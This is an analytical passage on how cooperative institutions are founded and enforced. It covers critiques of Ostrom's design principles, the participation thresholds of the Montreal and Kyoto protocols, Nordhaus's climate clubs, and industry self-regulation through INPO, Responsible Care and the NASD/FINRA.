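Frances Cleaver and other critics worry that the principles can exist on paper while powerful people control the institution in practice. A village may give everyone a vote while a few families or officials make the decisions. Cox and colleagues reply that these critics do not claim that genuine participation is harmful. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help a researcher who has only the written rules. At Endabeg in Tanzania, every resident belonged to the village assembly, but the assembly was ineffective for making decisions about the communal pasture.

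Cleaver also questioned whether sanctions are always needed. In the villages she studied in Zimbabwe's Nkayi District, people preferred to spend their time reaching a consensus on water. The village that seemed to cooperate best over water also had a busy social life and many other joint activities. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor had made a related argument in 1992, that Ostrom's successful cases all involved a "community of mutually vulnerable actors" and that this was more basic than her design principles. People who depend on one another in many ways can punish a cheat by withdrawing help in other matters, and they have more to lose by cheating. On this view, the community comes first and makes the design principles possible, so the principles would be much less useful to founders who have little else to do with one another.

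Agrawal is among the critics who say that the principles neglect the world outside the group. Markets are the best-studied example. In 48 irrigation communities in southern India, farmers with closer connections to towns and markets generally cooperated less. In Papua New Guinea, communities near markets had probably overfished the more valuable species on their reefs. A road or a buyer gives people a reason to take more, and may give them other ways to earn a living, so they depend less on the shared resource and one another. But other researchers have found that the prospect of sales encourages people to organise. The forest results fit both findings, since nearby markets were associated with more founding but less success.

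Cox and colleagues accept that the principles are incomplete in this respect. They rightly argue that the omission does not invalidate the associations they found, but it does limit what can be predicted from them. An institution with all eight principles in place may still fail when a new road changes what its members want.

Most of the cases are also small and local. Oran Young and Fikret Berkes doubted that principles derived from villages would apply to much larger systems. Cox and colleagues said they could not test this because their data included no large systems. They thought it plausible that four of the ideas would carry over: matching burdens to benefits, resolving disputes, nesting and giving members a say.

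Other critics fear that governments and charities will use the principles as a blueprint. A single rule can fail when it covers varied conditions, as happened on Canada's west coast. The government set overall catch quotas for the groundfish fishery, and crews responded by dumping unwanted fish and misreporting their catch, until the fishery had to close in 1995. It reopened with more than 50 separate areas, transferable quotas and a neutral observer on every vessel. Ostrom used this case to argue against simple blueprints, and she later moved towards diagnosing each problem before choosing rules for it.

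Cox and colleagues think the principles can be part of such a diagnosis. For example, they recommend working out which kind of monitoring suits a resource, not just checking that some exists. Visweswaran and Laerhoven (2024), in *Designing NGO Interventions in Forest Commons of the Western Ghats, India*, found ten charities already working in roughly this way. The charities used most of the principles but combined their activities differently depending on the place and the stage of the project.

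## What makes it safer or cheaper to be among the first to join?

Early members of an institution may pay for it, or restrain themselves, while others wait to see what happens. Founders can reduce this risk, or leave the expense to a member who can bear it. Treaties show how, because their founders can't rely on a court to bind a country that refuses to join, whereas a California court bound the city of Hawthorne.

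The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its members have since eliminated most of those chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. It took seven years to come into force, and the United States abandoned it during that time.

### Waiting until enough others join

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols both protected early joiners with a minimum participation threshold, as West Basin's interim agreement had done. No country was bound until enough others had ratified (formally accepted) the treaty. The table gives the Montreal terms from the United Nations Environment Programme's copy of *Article 16* and the Kyoto terms from the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

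| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | September 1987 | December 1997 |
| Countries that had to ratify | 11 | 55 |
| Share they had to cover | Two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | 55% of industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 |
| In force | 1 January 1989 | 16 February 2005 |

Both thresholds counted pollution as well as countries, so however many small countries joined, they could not bring either treaty into force while the big polluters stayed out.

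The Montreal Protocol took effect on the earliest date its terms allowed. According to Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air*, the United States and the European Community made about three-quarters of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals the treaty covered. The founders therefore needed few other large producers to join.

Shortly before the signing, the United States proposed a higher threshold for the treaty to take effect. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reported that this would have given a potential veto to any country making at least 10% of the world's CFCs, including Japan and the Soviet Union. That implies a threshold of about 90%. It would have protected early joiners better, since fewer competitors could have stayed outside the treaty, but several American allies opposed it. The Soviet Union was still studying the treaty when the other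 large producers endorsed it, so the American proposal would have made everyone wait for the Soviet decision.

### How Russia gained a veto over Kyoto

Under Kyoto's threshold, the treaty could take effect even if countries with up to 45% of the industrial countries' emissions stayed out. The United States, with about 36%, announced in March 2001 that it would not ratify. That left room for only another 9% to stay out, and Russia's share was 17.4%. *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol* reported that by early 2004 more than 120 countries had ratified but were still 11 percentage points short. The threshold protected all of them from having to act alone, but it also meant they could not go ahead without Russia.

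The Kyoto Protocol posed little risk to Russia. Russia's target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about 30% since then as Soviet-era industry collapsed. It could also sell its unused allowances. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, concluded from interviews in Moscow and Washington that President Putin delayed ratification partly to win concessions on other matters.

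Russia gained twice from its position. McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, report that at a 2001 conference in Marrakesh it nearly doubled its credit for carbon absorbed by managed forests, which raised its effective limit to 105% of 1990 emissions. Russia then turned to its application to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union could block the application, and wanted Russia to let its domestic gas prices rise to world levels first. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) described Kyoto as valuable leverage for Russia in these talks. In May 2004 the EU agreed to support Russia's membership. The Russian parliament's lower house approved Kyoto that October by 334 to 73, according to PBS NewsHour's *Russian Duma Approves Kyoto Protocol* (2004). McLean and Stone point out that higher gas prices would have reduced Russian emissions far more than joining Kyoto did.

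McLean and Stone call this a frank exchange, but Henry and Sundstrom note that neither side formally acknowledged one. Putin denied a formal bargain, though he also said that the EU's flexibility over the WTO would make Russia more favourable to Kyoto. Some of the Russian opposition was probably sincere. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, and a leading climate scientist, Yuri Izrael, kept attacking the treaty after Russia had ratified it, when their objections could no longer win anything. Bargaining explains the timing better than any change in what Russia stood to gain from Kyoto itself, but it was not the only reason for the delay.

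The concessions persuaded Russia to ratify, but it made little effort afterwards. In 2007, Russia became the last country with a Kyoto target to submit its first full inventory of emissions.

### A founder that can afford to go first

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a shared benefit to make providing it alone worthwhile. In such a group, the others don't have to trust one another, and nobody has to wait until enough members have joined.

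However, that member will provide only as much as suits his own interest. The economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, showed how much this matters for climate change. In his simplest model, countries differ only in size, and each taxes carbon according to the damage that it suffers itself:

a country's own carbon price = its share of world output × worldwide damage per ton.

If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with 16% of world output will choose a carbon price of $4. Ten equal countries would each choose $2.50, a tenth of the price that would be best for all of them together. If one country had half of world output and five others had a tenth each, the average would rise to $7.50. A large member therefore helps, but the average is still far below $25. Using countries' actual sizes, Nordhaus estimated the average at about 12% of the best price.

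Small coalitions add little to this. In the same model, only groups of two or three countries are stable, much as Barrett found for treaties in general. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, and the average price would still be only a fifth of the best one.

Political scientists have debated the theory of hegemonic stability, according to which international cooperation depends on a dominant founder. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that free trade needs a leading power to create and sustain it. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* summarises the evidence that supporters draw from monetary history: Britain upheld the gold standard in the nineteenth century, and the United States upheld the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates until 1971. Between the world wars, when Britain was too weak to lead and the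 United States was unwilling, the system was unstable. This evidence covers only a few periods, and much else changed between them.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version, the leader provides a benefit that smaller countries enjoy while contributing little. In the coercive version, the leader makes them contribute. The difference matters to a small country deciding whether to welcome a dominant founder. Snidal also noted that both versions assume that the benefit is a public good and that countries cannot act collectively without a leader. The second assumption is doubtful, because in the founding game three equal players can set up an institution when each is pivotal.

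*The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) shifted attention from who supplies international rules to why governments want them. Shared rules make later agreements easier to reach and give governments information about one another, so members may keep an institution going after its dominant founder has declined. This is a strong reply to the claim that cooperation needs a leader permanently, but a weaker one to the claim that it needs a leader at the start, when there are no shared rules yet to make agreement easier.

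Depending on a large founder is also risky, because the founder may help write the rules and then leave. Nordhaus notes that the United States was deeply involved in designing the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

A political entrepreneur, someone who takes on the bargaining in the hope of advancing a cause or a career, can sometimes make up for the lack of a large founder. Environmental Defense, an American charity, did this between Russia and the EU. Its senior economist, Alexander Golub, told Henry and Sundstrom that the charity had suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU dropped its demand over gas prices. This is the charity's own account of its influence. A go-between like this can find out what each side would accept without either having to make an offer. But the concession itself had to come from the EU, which could make it only because its members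 had already built an institution that bargained for them.

Paying others to join may also make the group unstable. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that gain 300 units by cooperating and decide by majority how to share them. They may start with 100 each, but two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the two a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end. Nordhaus thought that Kyoto's separate national targets encouraged this kind of bargaining, and preferred a single carbon price for everyone.

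### Rewards for members and penalties for outsiders

A country that expects others to provide a public good has less reason to wait if it loses something by waiting. The Montreal Protocol required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and it planned later bans on products containing them. A chemical company therefore could not escape the limits by moving to a non-member country and selling back to the members. The ban cost members little because they were giving up the chemicals anyway. A general trade embargo would have cost them much more, and Barrett's doubts that countries would carry out a costly threat would have applied.

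The treaty's definitions also affected which members would gain. Reinstein, the American official responsible for chemical trade policy, recalled in an ADST oral history that the Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so under that limit they could have kept their home market supplied by exporting less. American negotiators favoured limiting consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The final treaty limited both.

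Barrett's review of existing treaties, as Nordhaus summarises it, found very few that persuaded countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done alone. Those few included penalties from outside the issue itself, such as trade measures. But trade measures did not bring everyone into the Montreal Protocol. China and India would not join without technical and financial help, which the richer members agreed to provide in 1990.

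The reward for joining early can also come from a different institution. Countries applying to join the EU had to ratify the environmental treaties it belonged to, including Kyoto. McLean and Stone estimate that being an advanced applicant turned an otherwise average country's surplus of emission allowances into a required cut of about 295 million tons of carbon dioxide. Poland, an applicant, ratified in 2002, and the European Commission later made it reduce its planned allowances by 16.5%. This kind of reward works only if there is already an institution that people badly want to join.

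Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" that would create such a reward. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculated what the United States would gain or lose, in billions of dollars a year, if other rich countries had formed a club with a price of $25 a ton and a 4% tariff.

| | United States stays out | United States joins |
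|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −0.3 | −11.9 |
| Climate damage avoided | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| **Total without a tariff** | **7.0** | **−1.2** |
| Effect of the tariff | −15.6 | 36.7 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **−8.6** | **35.5** |

Without the tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion better off staying out, but with it, the country would be $44.1 billion better off joining. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by taxing imports from countries still outside. Even without that gain, it would lose only $1.2 billion by joining, compared with $8.6 billion by staying out.

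Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, each combining one of four carbon prices with a tariff between zero and 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices. When he started with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the group collapsed every time.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | What the simulation found |
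|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full benefits with a tariff of 3% |
| $25 | 18% | Full benefits with a tariff of 3% |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the benefits with a tariff of 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Membership incomplete even with a tariff of 10% |

The tariff loses its effect at high carbon prices because joining costs more while the penalty stays the same. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would have to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to join at $25, but from $10 to join at $100, and the last steps of the increase are the most expensive.

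The model makes founding a club look easier than it would be. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because countries would first have changed international trade law to forbid it. Under that assumption, the United States would gain $23 billion a year even as a club's only member, by putting a 2% tariff on all imports. In practice, its trading partners would probably respond with their own tariffs, and agreeing to change trade law is itself a collective-action problem. Nordhaus had no clear answer to how a club would start, and warned that a club could endanger the open trading system. He still argued for one five years later, in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), because Kyoto and the 2015 Paris climate agreement had both relied on voluntary participation.

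### Starting with weak powers

Founders can also make joining easier by asking for very little at first. The countries that protected the ozone layer began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which obliged them only to take "appropriate measures" (Czech Ministry of the Environment, 2025). The Montreal Protocol added numerical limits two years later. Its original text first froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then required members to halve it by 1999 (FCDO, 1990). Members could cancel the halving by a two-thirds vote, if those in favour also accounted for two-thirds of consumption (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2018).

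The members tightened the limits instead. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, if they can't reach a consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough to lower the permitted amount of a chemical already on the list. Adding new chemicals takes an amendment, which each country ratifies separately, and the members have adopted five. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the treaty at first covered five CFCs and a few related chemicals, and by 2008 it covered 96 chemicals. *Benchmarks* also cites an estimate that the world had stopped using 96% of the controlled substances by 2006. The latest amendment, in force since 2019, should cut another group of chemicals, which warm the climate, by more than 80% over 30 years, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*.

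Critics of this approach object that weak institutions often stay weak. Members who joined because the rules were lax may resist stricter ones, and this is easier when changes require broad agreement. McLean and Stone make this point about the EU, where the need for large majorities or consensus tends to preserve existing rules. This benefits the EU because new members must accept its full body of law before they get a vote. A group that began with lax rules and the same voting procedure would tend to keep its lax rules.

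The climate treaties support the critics. They also began with a framework agreement, in 1992, which set industrial countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The EU then sought a binding cut of 15%. At Kyoto the countries agreed on an average cut of 3.4% from 1990 levels. After the concessions at Marrakesh, the effective average was 1% above 1990 levels, and the United States had already left. Each round of bargaining gave countries another chance to ask for easier terms.

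A weak start can therefore lead to very different results, and these two cases cannot show how often it works. The ozone countries had advantages besides their voting rule. Within about a month of the signing, scientists had found strong evidence linking CFCs to ozone loss over Antarctica. Countries could also replace a few families of chemicals more easily than coal, oil and gas. Still, the voting rule let most members act on the new evidence without waiting for the most reluctant one. West Basin's institutions also grew from a weak start, but with help from a court and a legislature.

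Nordhaus's simulation supports modest terms for a different reason. With medium tariffs, a club that required a carbon price of $100 a ton achieved a lower average price worldwide than one that required $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff instead of joining. But the simulation covers a single period, so it cannot show whether members who joined at $50 would later accept $100.

### How the devices affect one another

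The Montreal founders combined these devices. Modest first steps made the threshold easier to reach, and the threshold ensured that the trade ban would start with enough members to hurt outsiders. In Nordhaus's model, a tariff has little effect when only a few regions charge it. Kyoto had a threshold but no penalty for staying out. The United States faced no tariff for leaving, and Russia could improve its terms by waiting.

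Some combinations create new difficulties. A rule that lets most members tighten the limits later makes weak initial limits more useful, but makes joining riskier for a country that expects to be outvoted. West Basin's producers had the same worry about being outvoted before they agreed to share a district with their larger neighbour. A founder large enough to pay for others is usually also large enough that a threshold based on size can't be met without it.

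The threshold involves a similar trade-off. A high one protects early joiners from competitors who stay out, but it lets a single large party hold up everybody else. Kyoto's 55% was lower than Montreal's two-thirds, yet it still gave Russia a veto, because once the United States withdrew, the remaining countries could not reach 55% without it. Founders therefore have to consider who could block the agreement if their largest member left. A threshold of 40% would have let Kyoto take effect without either the United States or Russia, but its members would then have had to limit their emissions while countries responsible for more than half of the industrial world's emissions did not.

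## What happened when competing firms built their own overseer?

Companies in three American industries have built bodies to oversee their own conduct. The owners of nuclear power plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a code of conduct, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Securities dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became part of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007. INPO, FINRA and the trade association behind Responsible Care are all self-regulatory organizations, which an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its own firms.

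Unlike countries negotiating a treaty, these companies had a government above them. Its support for the new body varied a great deal.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body or programme | INPO, 1979 | Responsible Care, 1989 | NASD, 1939; FINRA since 2007 |
| What prompted it | Three Mile Island | Bhopal and falling public trust | The 1929 crash and the regulation that followed |
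| Who paid | Plant owners | Member companies | Members, through fees |
| Could a firm stay out? | In theory, but it could hardly get insurance | Yes | At first, on worse trading terms; not now |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment before other chief executives; a report to the regulator | Loss of membership, a threat the association had not carried out by 2000 | Censure, fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Public authority behind it | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None that enforced the code | Securities and Exchange Commission |
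| Results | Large improvement, uncertain cause | No better than outsiders on pollution; possibly fewer accidents | Regular enforcement with serious lapses; no outsiders to compare |

### A reputation that competitors share

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King argue that chemical companies share a reputation rather than a canal or fishing ground. If the public can't tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one damages them all. Governments may also hold a whole industry responsible. When American officials could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, they charged every chemical producer a fee for the cleanup.

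To measure this shared risk, Barnett and King tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. Over the whole period, the company that had the accident lost about 1.4%, so in the years after Bhopal its competitors lost nearly as much.

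A risk of this kind gives companies a reason to found an overseer, but not to obey it. Suppose an industry has ten equal companies, and each will have an accident unless it spends 15 units on precautions. Every accident costs each company 10 units in lost trust. If all ten take precautions, each spends 15 and avoids losing 100, so they would all gain from an overseer that enforced precautions. But a company that skips them saves 15 and loses only 10 from its own accident, while its nine competitors lose 90 between them. The companies therefore face the founding game again, with safety as the public good.

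The result changes if the company responsible also suffers a loss that the others don't, such as a wrecked plant or a lawsuit. In this example, a private loss of more than 5 units would make the precautions worthwhile without any overseer. A shared reputation therefore matters most when this private loss is small.

Baniak and Grajzl build the same effect into a model of accident law, in which one firm's precautions lower the expected reputational losses of every other firm. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that a code of conduct can attract careless companies, which may join because membership makes them look like the careful ones. They may then adopt the code formally but do little to carry it out.

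Companies can also protect their reputation without changing what they do, because a trade association can win back public trust with advertising. Publicity can't keep fishers who overfish from running out of fish. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* suggests that this difference may make industry codes harder to enforce than the rules of a fishery.

### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

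After Three Mile Island, the owners of nuclear plants realised that an accident anywhere in the country could threaten them all. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Investors evidently agreed, because electric utilities in general lost market value after the accident.

The owners were also tied together financially. Jack Devanney, a commentator scornful of the government regulator, points out that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, effectively made the plants one another's insurers. In his account, the industry set up INPO without legislation or an executive order, paid for it, and staffed its inspection teams with experienced plant operators. Membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant that refused INPO's inspections would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Owners therefore had little chance to free-ride on one another's caution.

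In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees called this kind of oversight communitarian regulation and judged it a surprising success. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. They know enough to judge his excuses and have a strong interest in seeing him improve.

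INPO could also act more forcefully by disclosing its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that it did this twice. The NRC then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By turning to the NRC, INPO could sanction a plant severely without any legal power of its own.

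Conditions in the industry were unusually favourable for a shared overseer. There were few companies, and they competed with one another much less than chemical companies did because governments regulated the electricity business. A utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less.

The plants ran much better in the decades after INPO's founding. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to government figures. Output measures reliability, which is related to safety but isn't the same. Most of the rise also came more than ten years after INPO began, when several states were opening their electricity markets to competition and owners had more to gain from keeping their reactors running. The NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience.

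Accident records are even harder to interpret. No American commercial reactor had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island in the forty years after it, but serious accidents are so rare that a long run without one could be luck. An industry that averages one serious accident every twenty years has a better than one-in-three chance of going twenty years without any, even if it changes nothing.

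There is also no group of plants outside INPO to compare with its members. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, who have studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, note that in most concentrated industries nearly all the firms join such a programme at about the same time. Anything else that changed in those years then looks like an effect of the programme. The chemical industry is the exception, because most of its companies never joined.

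### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

Public opinion of the chemical industry was already poor in 1980, when 30% of Americans viewed it favourably and 40% unfavourably. By 1990 the figures were 14% and 58%. Polls showed that people who didn't live near a chemical plant didn't distinguish between companies, so a company could do little to improve its standing on its own. Jennifer Nash, who has compared trade associations' environmental codes, observes that the codes appeared in industries the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

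The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required members to keep reducing their waste but let each decide by how much. A company could have met this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

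Every year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code but had never done so, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was partly responsible, since it often restricts the penalties rival companies may impose on one another.

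King and Lenox tested whether the code worked anyway. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. These members were generally large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox took data on each plant's toxic emissions from a federal register and weighted every chemical by how dangerous it was. They then worked out how much a plant of the same size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

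The companies that had joined by 1990 tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest. Olson's theory would predict this, since these companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But they were also dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, which fits Lenox's worry about which companies such a code attracts.

Members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their plants. King and Lenox separately compared the years before and after 1990 and found that yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress since joining, even though non-members were improving faster.

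Responsible Care may have pushed the companies that stayed out to improve, by drawing the attention of campaigners and officials to them. These figures can't confirm that, and the evidence about members is weaker than it looks. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership brought no visible improvement than that it made companies worse.

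Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised King and Lenox's study on two grounds. Companies that expected difficulty in cutting pollution may have joined the programme to get help, in which case the programme did not cause their slow progress. The study also relied on plants' unreliable reports of how their output had changed. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

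To separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the reasons for joining, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the circumstances of a company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, for example, joining costs it less because it already has to do some of the work, but nothing has directly changed at its plant in Louisiana. If the programme works, plants like the one in Louisiana should become cleaner when pressure elsewhere leads their owners to join.

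In a study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, members' plants reduced their pollution no more than similar plants outside the programme. In some versions of the analysis, joining raised a plant's toxic air pollution by 7% to 9% compared with similar plants, enough to cancel about a year of the general decline. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version of the study, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants, and later researchers cite it as evidence that the programme was counterproductive.

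Responsible Care seemed to solve the problem that had led companies to create it. Barnett and King found that once the programme began, an accident at one company hardly affected its competitors' share prices. This change occurred mainly after accidents at member companies. Members had opened their plants to visitors, paid for advertising and improved an emergency centre that gave out information after a spill, which may have reassured people.

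Companies outside the programme gained as much protection as members did, free-riding on the members' outreach. This protection came without the cleaner plants that might have justified it. We can't tell from share prices whether people outside the industry had learned something true about members' safety or had merely stopped worrying. King and Lenox had warned that a common code could make the worst companies harder to pick out by making all companies look alike.

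The record may be better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the years before outside certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) lists it among the studies that found self-regulation improved companies' performance. Members had more reason to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, since an explosion can wreck the company's own plant and make the news. If the accident record is in fact better, the code worked best where companies already had their own reason to follow it.

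### Chemicals: after outside certification

By 2002 Responsible Care was losing its value to members. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that American law covered 75% of the programme's original activities by then, up from 13% in 1988. Some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. The association had offered members a voluntary review by their peers since 1996, but it did not cover emissions or whether a plant was breaking the law.

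The association therefore announced that every member would have to get certified by independent auditors. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and repeat them every three years. The auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 plants are now subject to these audits.

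This change let researchers test whether outside checks were what the programme had lacked. Vidovic and colleagues compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change over the same years at other chemical plants. Emissions fell in both groups, and certification did not clearly change how fast they fell at members' plants. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and also reports no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on how likely or severe they were.

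A likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system, not its results. A company must show that it sets environmental goals and monitors its progress, but it chooses the goals itself. However, Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard that also certifies management systems, that found certified plants cut their pollution more than others. Certification may work in some settings, or the two chemical studies may have missed a small benefit, since an average effect that is statistically indistinguishable from zero isn't necessarily zero.

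The association now publishes more figures than it did in the 1990s. Its 2025 summary reports that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017, and that their sulphur oxide emissions have fallen 39% relative to production. The summary doesn't compare members with non-members, so these figures are no better evidence than the halving of emissions in the 1990s.

### Securities: an overseer with legal powers

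Investment bankers tried self-regulation without legal backing long before the chemical industry did. In 1912 they formed the Investment Bankers' Association of America, which promised to raise standards and protect the public. It had no power to enforce anything, and many members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*.

The stock market crash of 1929 and the Depression changed what some bankers wanted. A 1933 law allowed industries to write codes of conduct that the government would enforce, and the bankers wrote one. They worked under it for about eighteen months before the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1935. The committee behind the code carried on. Congress had created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, and in 1936 the committee began working with it on a replacement.

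The Maloney Act of 1938 covered dealers who traded securities outside the stock exchanges. The SEC wrote most of the first draft. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, a committee drawn mostly from large firms then revised it, hoping to keep as much autonomy as possible. The final law let dealers form an association that made and enforced its own rules if it registered with the SEC and accepted its supervision. The SEC could also regulate dealers directly. Congress avoided the expense of a larger SEC because the association's members would pay for most of the oversight.

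The NASD registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. Firms had a strong financial reason to join, because the law let members trade with one another at wholesale prices while non-members had to pay retail. This penalty worked much like the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club and cost members little to impose. The SEC Historical Society calls the arrangement "government-sanctioned cartelization". Still, an SEC study found that only about 4,750 of the 5,785 dealers registered in 1962 were members. Membership has since become compulsory, and anyone who wants to trade securities legally in the United States must now register with FINRA, according to *FINRA & NASD*, a law firm's guide.

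From the beginning, the NASD could inspect its members' books and censure, fine, suspend or expel them. It used these powers under SEC supervision, according to FINRA's *Our History*. In 1942 the NASD required its members to hold a minimum amount of capital, which would have kept out some less reputable firms. The SEC disallowed the rule because, under the law, membership was meant to be open to the whole industry. In 1945 the SEC decided that the NASD had no authority to enforce agreements on minimum prices. An effective overseer may itself need supervision, because members can use the power to punish cheating against competitors who charge less.

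The NASD's enforcement was limited for many years. Unpaid officers and committee members ran the organization across fourteen districts, and by 1947 it had enough staff to examine a third of its members' main offices each year. An SEC study in 1963 concluded that the NASD relied too much on committees and badly lacked professional management. The NASD raised its fees and hired its first paid president in 1964, and by 1973 it had about 400 staff.

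The conflict of interest persisted even with more staff. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police dealers who had coordinated prices at investors' expense on Nasdaq, the stock market the NASD owned. Potter's *FINRA* describes how the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. FINRA still has authority only over its members, and because it is private, the public has fewer ways to hold it accountable than it has for a government agency.

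FINRA's effect on dealers' conduct is unknown. It fines and expels some members, whereas the chemical association punished none in the years that King and Lenox studied. But the number of penalties could rise because enforcement has improved or because misconduct has spread, and there is no similar group of dealers outside FINRA to compare with its members.

### How much did government backing matter?

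King and Lenox thought the NRC might explain why INPO had succeeded and Responsible Care had not. They proposed that an industry code needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in sparing it or harming a rival. These could be government, independent certifiers or campaign groups. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later put the threat of regulation, or pressure from outside groups, first among the features of effective programmes and impartial checks second. *Banks' Reputation Commons* similarly argues that an industry can protect its shared reputation if it can punish and exclude members.

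The chemical industry's experience since 2005 fits this view, because certification added checks but no credible penalty. It also fits the simpler explanation that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. The contrast with nuclear power is hard to interpret too, because INPO had fewer members, less competition among them and an insurance requirement that kept everyone in. Any one of these might explain the difference.

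The investment bankers offer a better comparison because the same industry organised itself both with and without legal backing. Their 1912 association could not punish anybody, whereas Congress gave the NASD the authority to do so. Congress also gave firms a reason to join the NASD. The earlier association could not have offered one without facing the same competition law that hampered the chemical companies. This is good evidence that government backing changes what an industry body can do. It is weaker evidence about dealers' behaviour, which nobody measured consistently before and after.

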